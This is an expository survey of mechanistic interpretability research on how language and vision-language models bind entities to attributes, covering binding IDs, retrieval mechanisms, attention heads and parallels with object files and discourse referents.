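A head that copies "Mary" into the answer is useful only if the model already has the information that Mary, not John, is the right person. When a text contains several people and facts, the model needs some record of which fact belongs to whom. Linking attributes to people or objects in this way is a form of binding. Researchers mostly study it by changing the vectors at the names and attributes and observing how the answers change.

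### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B, a GPT-type model, short texts about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and supply the capital from general knowledge.

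They proposed that the model marks the name and the country in each pair with the same abstract index, which they call a binding ID. A question about Bob then leads to the country that has Bob's ID. For a name e and a country a in pair number k, the activations are

$$z_E=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad z_A=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

where f is the content part and b is the binding part. The name and the country share the index k, but the vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) need not be identical. They only have to be recognisable as a pair to later layers.

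Suppose each activation consisted of three numbers, with the content in the first two and the index in the third:

| Token | Content | Index | Index after swapping the countries' IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (3, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| France | (1, 4) | −1 | 1 |
| Bob | (2, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| Thailand | (5, 2) | 1 | −1 |

The swap adds 2 to the index of France and subtracts 2 from the index of Thailand. The content stays the same, but Bob's index now matches that of France, so the model should answer that Bob lives in Paris.

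A real network has no separate number for the index. Feng and Steinhardt therefore averaged the difference between the activations of the second and first countries over 500 samples. Any country can appear in either place, so the content parts roughly cancel and leave b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second swaps their IDs. They did the same with the names and measured how often the answer still agreed with the original text:

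| IDs swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The measure compares only the two cities the text implies, so a score near 0% means the model swapped the answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The swapped links also affected further reasoning. With the facts that the person in Paris likes tan and the person in Edinburgh likes rust added to the question, swapping one set of IDs lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy on who likes which colour from 73–79% to 24–28%.

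In another test, Feng and Steinhardt changed the positions that the attention formula assigns to the vectors, as if the two names had traded places. The answers hardly changed, which means the link is in the vectors themselves and not in their positions.

The IDs also transfer between kinds of text. With three pairs, removing the IDs lowered accuracy to about chance (one in three). Inserting IDs from texts that list all the names before all the countries raised it to 87%, and IDs from texts about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for the model's usual IDs for this task. The mechanism therefore doesn't require a name and its attribute to share a sentence, and it isn't specific to people.

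Language models don't always use abstract IDs to link entities, however. In a multiple-choice task, Feng and Steinhardt found that Tulu-13B, a model tuned to follow instructions, seemed to store each option's letter directly in the vectors at the end of the option's text. Copying only those vectors from a prompt with the letters reversed also reversed the links between letters and options, even though the text and order of the options were the same in both prompts. An abstract ID would have been the same in both prompts, so copying it would not have changed the links.

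### Order of mention

Li and colleagues could not separate identity from position when the cars were identical. A similar separation is easier in text, because one can add words without changing the order of the entities.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts that place seven objects in seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They recorded the vector of the box label in the question and looked for the directions along which it varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction corresponded to the order in which the text mentioned the boxes.

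Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for Box Z, the first box, along this direction. In one example, one step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", two steps changed it to "map", and six steps changed it to the last object, "meat". The steps did not match the order perfectly, since three steps still gave "map" and the model never answered "coat".

They put filler phrases of different lengths in front of the texts to test whether the direction only recorded token position. The coordinate correlated strongly with order of mention and hardly at all with filler length. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's position test, since a vector that already contains "second" keeps that information when its apparent position changes.

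Tracking the order of entities is different from binding them together. Dai and colleagues also wrote texts that mention an apple and a box without putting one in the other, and the direction followed order almost as closely as before. So the model numbers things whether or not they are related. Matching numbers can help it find the right pair in a regular list, but they don't record that the apple is in the box.

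### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe how a model can use such numbers to retrieve information. The method works much like a numbered cloakroom ticket, with one half pinned to a coat and the other given to its owner. One copy of the number, the address, sits beside the information to be retrieved, the payload. A second copy, the pointer, reaches a later token. An attention head matches the pointer, through its query, with the address, through the key, and copies the payload.

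Their stories have two characters who each fill a container, for example Bob a bottle with beer and then Carla a cup with coffee. The question asks what a character believes a container holds. Prakash and colleagues propose that Llama 3 70B answers with two lookbacks:

1. The order numbers of the character and the container lead to the matching drink and retrieve the drink's own order number.
2. The drink's order number leads back to the same token and retrieves the word.

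To test the second lookback, they wrote another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the last token's vector from this story into the model's run on the original one. The model should then answer "tea" if the vector contained the word itself, or "beer", which is right in neither story, if it contained only a pointer to the first drink.

Copying the vector at layers 34 to 52 gave "beer", and copying it after layer 56 gave "tea". The last token therefore receives a pointer first and the word later. The "beer" result is strong evidence for the pointer, because a general trace of the second story would be unlikely to produce that word. To test the first lookback, the team swapped the addresses and order numbers at the two drinks. At layers 33 to 38, this also changed "coffee" to "beer".

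The same study examines stories which state that one character can see what the other does. In these stories, the model forms an additional index for that relation and uses it to look up what the observed character did. These stories begin to test whether a record can change, but the basic stories and the box texts contain only fixed facts.

### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Most early experiments used two or three pairs, but the numbers become less reliable with longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups and found three ways that models retrieve an entity.

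Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" with the question "What does Tim love?" A second text reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. The experimenters copied the last token's vector from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. Each way of retrieval then predicts a different answer:

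| Retrieval | What the copied vector contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

If the copied vector had no effect, the answer would remain "tea".

Positional retrieval often fails in the middle of long lists. In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, it explained nearly all answers when the copied position was the first or last, but only about 20% when it was in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the model had only the approximate position.

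Lexical retrieval matches the name in the question with a copy of that name stored at the answer's position in the text. In "Tim loves tea", a GPT-type model can store information about "Tim" at "tea", but not the reverse, because it processes each word using only that word and the ones before it. Lexical retrieval therefore fails for "Who loves tea?", where the answer comes before "tea" in the text.

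In such cases the model relies on reflexive retrieval instead. "Tea" stores a pointer to "Tim", the "tea" in the question gets that pointer from the earlier "tea", and the last token uses it to find "Tim". Reflexive retrieval fails if the word the pointer refers to is missing from the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed this by making the answer in the second text "cod", which does not occur in the first. Copying the vector from the second text to the first did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did, because by then the vector contained the word itself.

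They combined the three in a small formula. For a list of n groups, the score of the answer in group i is

$$Y_i=w_P\,\mathcal N\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_L[i_L]\,\mathbf 1[i=i_L]+w_R[i_R]\,\mathbf 1[i=i_R]$$

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals favour. The first term is a bell curve around the right position, and its width σ depends on where that position is. With σ = 0.5, a neighbouring group gets 14% of the height at the centre, so the position is clear. With σ = 2, it gets 88%, and another signal has to decide.

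The formula matched Gemma's choices at about 0.95, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A model that always picks the group in the right position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. Dropping the lexical term lowered the formula's score to 0.75 when the answer came last in its group, and dropping the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69 when the answer came first.

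Inserting sentences without entities between the groups weakened lexical retrieval and made the positional information even less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, little positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

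Training on short lists can make the problem worse. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on texts with up to eight coloured shapes. At first, it relied almost entirely on position and got 37.2% right on longer lists. Further training that included images made it rely more on content.

### A grid of people and facts

A single number per person is not enough when a text gives several facts about each one. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied texts that give, for example, the birthplace and current home of several people. Each place has two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, which together define a cell in a grid:

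| | 1: was born in | 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

A question such as "like Sean to Phoenix, Jose to?" shows the relation with an example and names the person. The model needs the entry in row 2, column 1, which is "Austin".

The team fitted a linear map from the activations in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B to the two numbers. A few dimensions were enough to predict both almost perfectly. They then raised the relation number in the example by one, which should change the answer from "Austin" to "Berlin". This lowered the score for the original answer and raised the score for the expected one. Raising the person's number had the corresponding effect, and both results held in five kinds of text and in Qwen3 8B. Strengthening the activations along the grid's directions lowered accuracy, while changes along random directions had little effect.

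The relation number, which is the column in the grid, reflects the meaning of a relation as well as the order of the facts. When the team changed the order of the facts about the second and third people, a map fitted to the changed texts still explained about 80% of the variance in the original numbers. Relations with similar meanings also had similar positions in the grid.

Having the same person number is an equivalence relation, so it divides the facts into groups, just as the patches of an image are grouped into objects. A GPT-type model can therefore record groups in its vectors even though its attention weights cannot express them. But the texts were synthetic, and in real documents the map worked best on passages that resembled its training examples.

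### The heads that carry and use the index

The most detailed account of the heads involved comes from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They used path patching to find 72 heads with which Llama 7B answers questions about seven boxes. With all other heads replaced by their averages, the model was still right 66% of the time, the same as the full model. Random sets of heads scored 0%. The 72 heads form four groups:

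| Group | Token at which the heads act | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | the box label in the text | attend to words in the same clause |
| Position detectors | the box label in the question | obtain the position of the right object |
| Position transmitters | the last token | pass that position on |
| Value fetchers | the last token | attend to the object and copy it |

The team copied head outputs between prompts with different boxes and objects to identify what information each group of heads carries. In one pair, the first prompt asked about the box containing its third object, and the second asked about the box containing its first object. Copying the outputs of detectors or transmitters from the first prompt into the second tended to make the model name the second prompt's third object. These heads therefore carried the object's position, "third", rather than the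 object itself or the box's label.

The value fetchers use the position to choose where to attend, much as name movers use the signal to avoid "John". The value fetchers also account for much of the benefit of further training. Two versions of Llama tuned on arithmetic answered 82% of the questions correctly, and inserting the outputs of their value fetchers into the original model raised its accuracy to the same level.

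It is less clear which heads write the index. The structure readers are plausible candidates, but copying their outputs did not show that they carried the object, the label or the position, so their name is based only on their attention patterns. In the grid study, Dai and colleagues found a small set of middle-layer heads whose removal sharply lowered accuracy. Those heads affect the last token, long after the text has introduced the people, and the team leaves open how the grid arises.

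Gur-Arieh and colleagues traced the routes information takes by blocking attention between selected tokens. Blocking attention from the last token to the word in the question in layers 11 to 16 lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%. For questions that need reflexive retrieval, blocking attention from that word to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence lowered accuracy to 6%. For questions that allow lexical retrieval, accuracy was still 90% when attention from that word to all the entities in the text was blocked. These results support the view that reflexive retrieval requires an additional step, and they also mean that some of the heads involved match repeated words, like the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2.

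### Two people of the same kind

Names already distinguish Alice from Bob, so a stricter test of whether a model tracks individuals would use two people with the same description, such as two doctors. None of these studies includes exactly that case, but Feng and Steinhardt tested two people with the same name.

In one experiment, a model was given texts about two people with the same name. For example, Carol from Italy likes arts, Carol from Japan likes hunting, and the model had to answer what Carol from Italy likes. It was right every time. After the experimenters swapped the IDs of either the countries or the hobbies, it was wrong every time, and swapping both restored the right answers. The IDs therefore keep the two sets of facts apart without help from the name. However, the model could answer correctly just by linking "Italy" to "arts", so the test doesn't show that it represents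 two women called Carol.

The other studies cannot settle this either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues never repeat an entity within a list. If a list included two people called Ann, lexical retrieval would find both, and the model would need position or some other information to tell them apart.

Dai and colleagues came closer to testing reference with a text about a nurse and a CEO. The text says that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO in Canada, then that the person living in Singapore is male and the person living in Canada is female. "The CEO" and "the person living in Canada" are two mentions of one individual with different main words. The researchers applied their method to Tulu 2 13B and read the person's number from the vector at "female". The number matched the right person in 94% of the texts that went against stereotypes and 95% of those that agreed with them.

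When earlier researchers asked the model for the CEO's gender, it was right in only about 56% of the texts that went against stereotypes. Correct binding information can therefore be present without determining the answer. But in the published example, the CEO, Canada and "female" all come second. If every text follows that order, a readout that tracks only order would also be correct. Mentioning the person in Canada before the person in Singapore would test whether the readout tracks reference or just order.

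In a two-doctor test, a text could introduce one doctor who drives a van, plays chess and keeps bees, and another who rides a bicycle, paints and grows roses. An experimenter would change the person number the model assigns at the first mention of one doctor, before the model processes the facts about her. If the model keeps one record per doctor, all three facts should move to the new number together. If it stores separate links between facts, such as van to chess and chess to bees, those links should survive the change. If both doctors are women, replacing later mentions with "she" would show whether pronouns receive the same number.

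### Object files and discourse referents

Psychologists and linguists have proposed that people also keep a record for each individual. *The Reviewing of Object Files* (Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs, 1992) describes the best-known proposal for vision, the object file, which is a temporary record of one visible thing. It holds the colour, shape and other features seen so far, and a name if the viewer has recognised the object. The file is tied to its object by the object's path through space and time, not by its features. Someone who takes a shape in the sky first for a bird and then for a plane can therefore still see it as the same thing.

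In their experiments, viewers briefly saw different letters in two shapes. The letters vanished, the shapes moved, and one of the letters reappeared in one of the shapes. Viewers named it faster when it reappeared in its original shape than when it appeared in the other one. They had seen both letters, so familiarity alone cannot explain the difference. The proposed explanation is that the visual system matches the new input to an existing file, retrieves the file's earlier contents and updates it.

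*Discourse Referents* (Karttunen, 1976) introduced the term "discourse referent" for an entry in the conversation for an individual that may or may not exist in the world. "It is black" can follow "Bill has a car" but normally can't follow "Bill doesn't have a car", because the negative sentence introduces no particular car for "it" to refer to.

Heim developed this in the early 1980s into a theory of meaning that compares the listener's record to a file of numbered cards. "A doctor" opens a new card, and "the doctor" or "she" adds information to an existing one. After "A doctor met another doctor. She greeted him", there are two cards:

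| Card | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | is a doctor, met 2, greeted 2 |
| 2 | is a doctor, was met by 1, was greeted by 1 |

The number keeps the doctors apart even before the text gives any fact that distinguishes them. Like a binding ID, a card's number is separate from the content it marks. But a card depends on what a sentence means, while the order direction in the 2024 study by Dai and colleagues also numbers things that the text leaves unrelated. One could test whether "Bill doesn't have a car" gives "car" an index that a later "it" can use.

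Some philosophers, including François Recanati, treat both object files and discourse referents as mental files. Both keep an individual separate from its description, collect information about it over time and persist when that information is corrected. They also have to work together in ordinary conversation. If a van drives past and someone says "It needs new tyres", the listener connects "it" with the van, which nobody has mentioned, and adds the remark to what they know about the van from seeing it.

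Object files and discourse referents may still be alike in function but not in mechanism. People can follow only a few moving objects at once, often about four, whereas a novel can introduce dozens of characters. An object file depends on a path through space, but a discourse referent can stand for a person who is dead, absent or invented. If a single capacity handled both, it would have to accept continuous motion and words such as "she" as evidence that new information is about an individual it already tracks.

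## Models that take both images and text

A vision-language model can receive a picture of a van together with the remark "It needs new tyres". An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the picture into patch vectors. A small network converts these into tokens, which a GPT-type language model processes in one sequence with the words. Because an object in the picture and a phrase that refers to it pass through the same attention heads, these models offer the most direct test of whether object-segmenting heads and coreference heads perform the same function. The picture usually comes first in the sequence, so inside the language model the words can attend to the image patches but not the reverse.

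### Location as an index

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of coloured shapes on a grid, each shape covering 2 × 2 patches. A caption described all the shapes but one, and the model had to complete it. In layers 19 and 20, the vector at the last word mainly reflected the location of the object left out of the caption. In layers 23 to 27, it reflected that object's colour and shape. The model seems to find the location first, then use it to look up the features. Assouel and colleagues call this location marker a position ID. Like the binding IDs in text, it is separate from the content it marks, but it records a place in the picture instead of the order of mention.

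To find the heads involved, they patched head outputs at the last word. Suppose the original picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the prompt is "This is an image with a red square and a". The right answer starts with "blue". Outputs from two other pictures, with the same prompt, separate heads that carry the location from heads that carry the features:

| Picture that supplies the head's output | Answer if the head carries the location | Answer if it carries the features |
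|---|---|---|
| Blue circle left, red square right | red | blue |
| Red square left, green star right | blue | green |

In the first row, the missing object is on the left, so a head that carries only "left" sends the model to the red square in the original picture. The score for each head is

$$s=\big(\ell^{*}(a^{*})-\ell^{*}(a)\big)-\big(\ell(a^{*})-\ell(a)\big)$$

where ℓ and ℓ* are the logits before and after patching, a is the original answer and a* is the one that the patch should produce. If "red" is 6 below "blue" before the patch and 2 above it afterwards, the score is 8. A similar test at the caption's words revealed an earlier group of heads:

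| Heads | Main layers | Token that reads | Where the heads mostly attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic matching | 15–17 | words for an object in the caption | that object's patches |
| Position ID | 18–21 | last word | the preceding description in the caption |
| Feature retrieval | 21–27 | last word | the missing object's patches |

The semantic matching heads most resemble a coreference head, because they link a phrase to the thing it refers to. One exception is head 14 in layer 17, which attends from one object's description to the patches of the next object in reading order.

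A further test changed the keys of the image patches. For locations A and B, Assouel and colleagues averaged the difference between the keys there over many pictures, then added it to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from those at B:

$$K_A'=K_A+D_{A\to B},\qquad K_B'=K_B-D_{A\to B}$$

After this change in layers 21 to 28, the model answered questions about the colour of the object at A with the colour of the object at B 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of locations. The change was far less effective when made only in the earlier layers or in all layers at once.

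This is strong evidence that location steers the feature retrieval heads, but it doesn't show that the model groups patches. The experimenters chose which four patches made up each object and changed them together. The objects were also spaced apart on a grid, so a head that reads from the right place gets the right patches even if the model has no record of which patches belong together.

The position IDs were weaker, and the model made more mistakes, in pictures whose objects shared colours and shapes. With 16 objects, accuracy was 79% for varied objects and 59% for similar ones. Replacing the layer-18 vector at the last word with an average taken from varied pictures with the target in the same location raised accuracy on similar objects from 59% to 70%. The replacement supplies the target's location, so the gain shows that the later lookup still works, but it doesn't explain why the location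 was unclear.

### From a phrase to a region

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced a similar route in Qwen3-VL-8B. Their pictures are strips of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" They found 16 "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21 that act at the word "star". They then copied these heads' outputs from a run with another picture and question. In 85.9% of cases, the model gave the letter in the panel that the other run had selected, compared with at most 0.1% when they used random heads.

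They then patched queries and keys separately. Suppose the original question asks about a star and the other question asks about a heart. Copying the queries of eight heads from the other question made the model look for the heart in its own picture in 81.0% of cases. Giving eight heads the other picture's keys made the model look for the star at its location in the other picture in 83.1% of cases. So the queries encode which object the phrase describes, and the keys encode which object is at each location. These heads match complementary information, whereas TokenCut groups patches by comparing keys with keys.

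After the binding heads locate the panel, 16 relay heads move its location to the end of the prompt, and 32 "gaze heads" use it to read the letter from the picture. The relay heads are necessary for this. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped them from attending to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to random heads.

The binding heads also work when the question identifies the panel by colour, and they link letters that the model has just written to the panels they came from. If several panels contain a star, the model lists their letters from left to right and must track which panel it has reached. The team swapped two letters in the picture that the binding heads read, so that the last written letter appeared one panel further right. The model then skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases. When two successive matching panels contained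 the same letter, it wrote the letter twice in 95.8% of lists. The model therefore tracks its progress by location, which lets it distinguish two objects with the same label.

These heads resolve reference in a simple sense, but for "the star", matching the word's meaning with the picture is enough. That wouldn't work for "it", which doesn't describe a shape. Changing the prompt to "Find the star. What is the letter inside it?" could test whether the binding heads act at "it", or whether a text-only coreference head must first link "it" to "star".

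Heads with a similar role also matter for natural photographs. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes. Switching off 20 of these heads, about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while switching off 20 random heads had little effect. Heads found in one model were also critical in others that had the same language model but a different image encoder, so the language model largely determines which heads have this role.

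Switching off heads known for retrieving passages of text did less damage to the boxes than switching off the 20 heads, which suggests that finding a region and finding a passage rely on partly different heads. However, the comparison is uneven because the team selected the 20 heads on the same task it used to measure the damage. Switching off those 20 heads during a long text-only task would show how much the two sets overlap in function.

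### What the image encoder supplies

Gandikota and colleagues did not intervene on the image encoder, so their results don't show what it contributes. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this in five models in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name the colour of the square on one side of another.

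A linear probe could read each square's place in the row almost perfectly from the tokens that enter the language model. The probe gave the same answer for empty background near a square, so its answers divided each picture into strips. To test whether the strips matter, the team swapped tokens on the left and right with those from another picture, chosen so that only the information about order changed. Swapping the squares together with their strips reliably changed the model's answer, but swapping only the squares did not.

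The language model can also create this order information itself. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those from a picture containing only a square of the same colour, placed in the middle, and took the background tokens from an empty picture. Accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above chance. After this replacement, swapping only the square tokens in layers 11 to 20 changed the answer, so the language model had added order information to those tokens. The encoder is normally the main source of this information, and the language model acts as a backup.

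The encoder's signal also matters in everyday photographs. Across all image tokens, strengthening the directions the probes had found corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors about left, right, above and below, compared with 13.1% for random directions.

The signal describes the layout of the scene, which is different from IsSameObject, the property of two patches belonging to the same object. For example, a strip of empty background beside a square is not part of the square. A language model could receive an accurate map of locations from an encoder that never groups patches into objects.

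*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) provides the closest evidence that a language model uses groups of patches. In LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, the tokens on an object determine how large a box the model draws, while their arrangement inside the object's boundaries hardly matters. This effect depends on a small set of attention heads. However, a model could produce this result by drawing the box around every token that looks like a dog, without distinguishing one dog from two.

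No published study appears to have traced a patch-grouping signal from the image encoder into the attention heads that resolve a phrase. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* disrupted the signal in DINOv2 and measured the effect on segmentation and DINO's own loss, but did not attach a language model. Rawlekar and colleagues use Object-DINO to counter hallucination, in which a model names objects that are not in a picture, but an outside program picks the object heads.

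The missing experiment would show a model an image of two touching dogs and ask about "the dog on the left". An experimenter would shuffle the same-object information in the encoder, leave the location and category information intact, and measure whether the attention heads at the word "dog" still read from one whole animal. As a control, the experimenter would shuffle an equally large but unrelated part of the vectors.

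### How pictures change retrieval from text

If a language model uses some of the same mechanisms for pictures and text, training on pictures should change how it handles text. *Seeing to Generalize*, by Buzeta and colleagues, tests this with a 12-layer transformer. In the text version of the task, the prompt lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, assigns an item to each shape, and ends with a question about which item goes with "red". The model has to link red to the circle and the circle to its item. In the picture version, image tokens replace the list of shapes, and the rest stays in text.

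The table shows accuracy on text lists longer than the eight objects used in training. "Filler" means extra tokens placed between the shapes, and the model could not attend to these tokens.

| Training | Accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% |
| Text with filler | 57.5% |
| Text, then pictures, then both | 69.5% |
| Text, then pictures, then both, with filler | 83.6% |

Pictures contain many tokens and expose the model to higher position numbers. The filler controls for this and accounts for only part of the gain.

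Patching tests like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that training on pictures made the model rely less on position and more on content. Consistent with this, probes found the shape's colour in its token in the picture-trained models but hardly at all in the text-only one. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that models trained on pictures are less inclined to count positions because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture.

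This is compatible with the finding that vision-language models use position IDs. A position ID is the location of an object that the model has already found by matching its description, so it can serve as a pointer to that object even when location is useless as a clue to the answer. Counting to the fifth item in a list, by contrast, uses position to find the item, and it fails when lists get longer.

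Released vision-language models also match content more strongly, relative to position, than their text-only counterparts. Between Qwen3-8B and its vision-language version, this relative strength rose from 1.82 to 2.46, and accuracy on a text-only retrieval task rose from 62.6% to 76.0%. In the two previous Qwen generations, the relative strength increased much less, from 1.38 to 1.50 and from 1.22 to 1.28. These pairs may also differ in other parts of their training, so the small transformer gives better evidence that training on images causes the change.

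The study shows that a way of binding learned from pictures can carry over to text in the same weights, but not that a particular head binds in both. The picture-trained models learned two different methods, one that passes on the colour and one that passes on the shape, depending on the encoder and the random starting weights.

### Who is speaking

*Who Says What* (Jung, Jang and Chung, 2026) tested four models that take video, sound and text. In its videos, four animals in the corners of the screen each say the name of a country at a different time. The model has to name the animal by completing a sentence such as "Japan is said by the", or name the country when given the animal.

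The models seem to index sounds by time and animals by location. Take a video in which the tiger, at the top right, speaks last and says "Japan". The model answers in three steps:

1. The word "Japan" retrieves the time of the utterance, "fourth".
2. The time leads to a location, "top right".
3. The location leads to the animal there, "tiger".

Vector comparisons and patching both supported this order. But the models did poorly on the plain question, so Jung and colleagues ran this analysis with prompts that already matched the other three countries to their animals. Only the tiger was left, so a model could answer by elimination. However, using patching to change the time stored at "Japan" shifted the scores towards another animal, which suggests that the models didn't rely on elimination alone.

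Without the helpful prompt, the models failed at the step from time to location. Supplying the right time index had little effect on accuracy, but supplying the right location index improved it significantly. Some improvement is expected, since the location index reveals where the answer is. Still, the two results together suggest that the models could find the sound and name the animal but failed to connect them.

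Drawing a red box around whoever is speaking adds the connection between time and location to the video itself. On one benchmark of real conversations, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni from 39.0% to 41.9%, and brief training on videos with boxes raised it to 44.3%. On another, boxes alone added less than a percentage point, and boxes around the wrong person added nothing. A model can thus use times and locations as separate indexes with the same function without being able to convert reliably between them.

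### Matching that fails

Models show the same weakness when linking objects in pictures to text. Alonso, Azkune and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Struggle to Align Entities across Modalities*, gave models a scene of three to ten objects and a written list of the objects' properties. The list might give each object's name and shape but leave out its colour. To name the red object, the model has to find it in the picture, identify it as the only cylinder, and look up the cylinder in the list.

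| | Picture and list | Picture alone or list alone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 83.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.1% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 99.2% |

The models could search the image or the text almost perfectly but were much worse at connecting the two. Their wrong answers usually belonged to another object in the scene, which suggests that they linked the wrong object rather than made up an answer. With ten objects, Claude 3.5 scored almost 30 points lower than people. Asking it to reason step by step raised its overall score only to 86.2%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do. They do show that a model can search within pictures and within text very well before it can match entities between them.

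A change of language can also weaken the match. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, showed a LLaVA model two objects. The text assigned an item to each colour, and the question named a shape, sometimes in another language. They measured the log-probability of the right item minus that of the other object's item. With English throughout, the average margin was 5.45, or odds of about 230 to 1. With a Mandarin text and an Arabic question, it was 2.80, or about 16 to 1. Accuracy was still 90%, so it reflected little of this decline. Swapping the two objects' vectors had its greatest effect around layer 15 with one language and around layer 20 with two.

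Some of the decline may be unrelated to binding. Arabic needs more tokens, and 12% of the Arabic prompts exceeded the model's limit and lost part of their text. The paper also gives two different figures for Arabic alone, a margin 0.90 below English in one table and 2.55 below in another, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from mixing languages.

The heads that read the picture may be less sensitive to language. When Gandikota and colleagues asked about the shape of a coloured marker in four languages, the combined output of the gaze heads was nearly the same for one picture in two languages (cosine similarity 0.95), but less similar for two pictures in one language (0.50). Other heads then set the language of the answer. If LLaVA works similarly, the difficulty would lie in linking the words to each other or to the picture, not in reading the object's features.

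CLIP is a more extreme case because its image and text encoders never attend to each other. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, for both pictures and captions. A probe trained on either encoder can therefore recover which colour goes with which shape. Yet CLIP often fails to match a picture with the caption that has the right combination. Uselis and colleagues attribute this to the way each encoder builds its object vectors, which seems to require something close to memorising every combination. Small models they trained from scratch on enough combinations learned a rule that worked for new combinations in both encoders. Two encoders trained to agree can therefore learn to bind concepts in the same way, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

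### A shared format and a shared kind of head

For text, pictures and sound alike, models form indices that are separate from content. In text and pictures, experimenters can swap two indices by adding and subtracting an average difference between vectors. There is also some evidence that vision-language models give the same index to an object's image tokens and its mentions in the text, a finding that Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to Saravanan and colleagues.

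However, a shared format is a property of the vectors, and different heads can read and write it. In a vision-language model, any encoder head that groups patches has its own weights, so it is separate from every head in the language model, though it could be the same kind of head as one of them. Within the language model, the binding heads link words to places in the picture, but Gandikota and colleagues did not test whether they also link "she" to "Ada" when there is no picture.

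One experiment could test separately whether images and text share a pointer format and whether they share heads. It would give a single model the same facts either as a strip of panels or as a written list, and find the heads that locate the star in each version. The first test would copy the pointer for "third panel" into a run with the written list. If the model then named the third item in the list, the two versions would share an index. The second test would switch off the heads found with pictures and repeat the text-only questions. The pointer might well transfer even if the model didn't need those heads for text.
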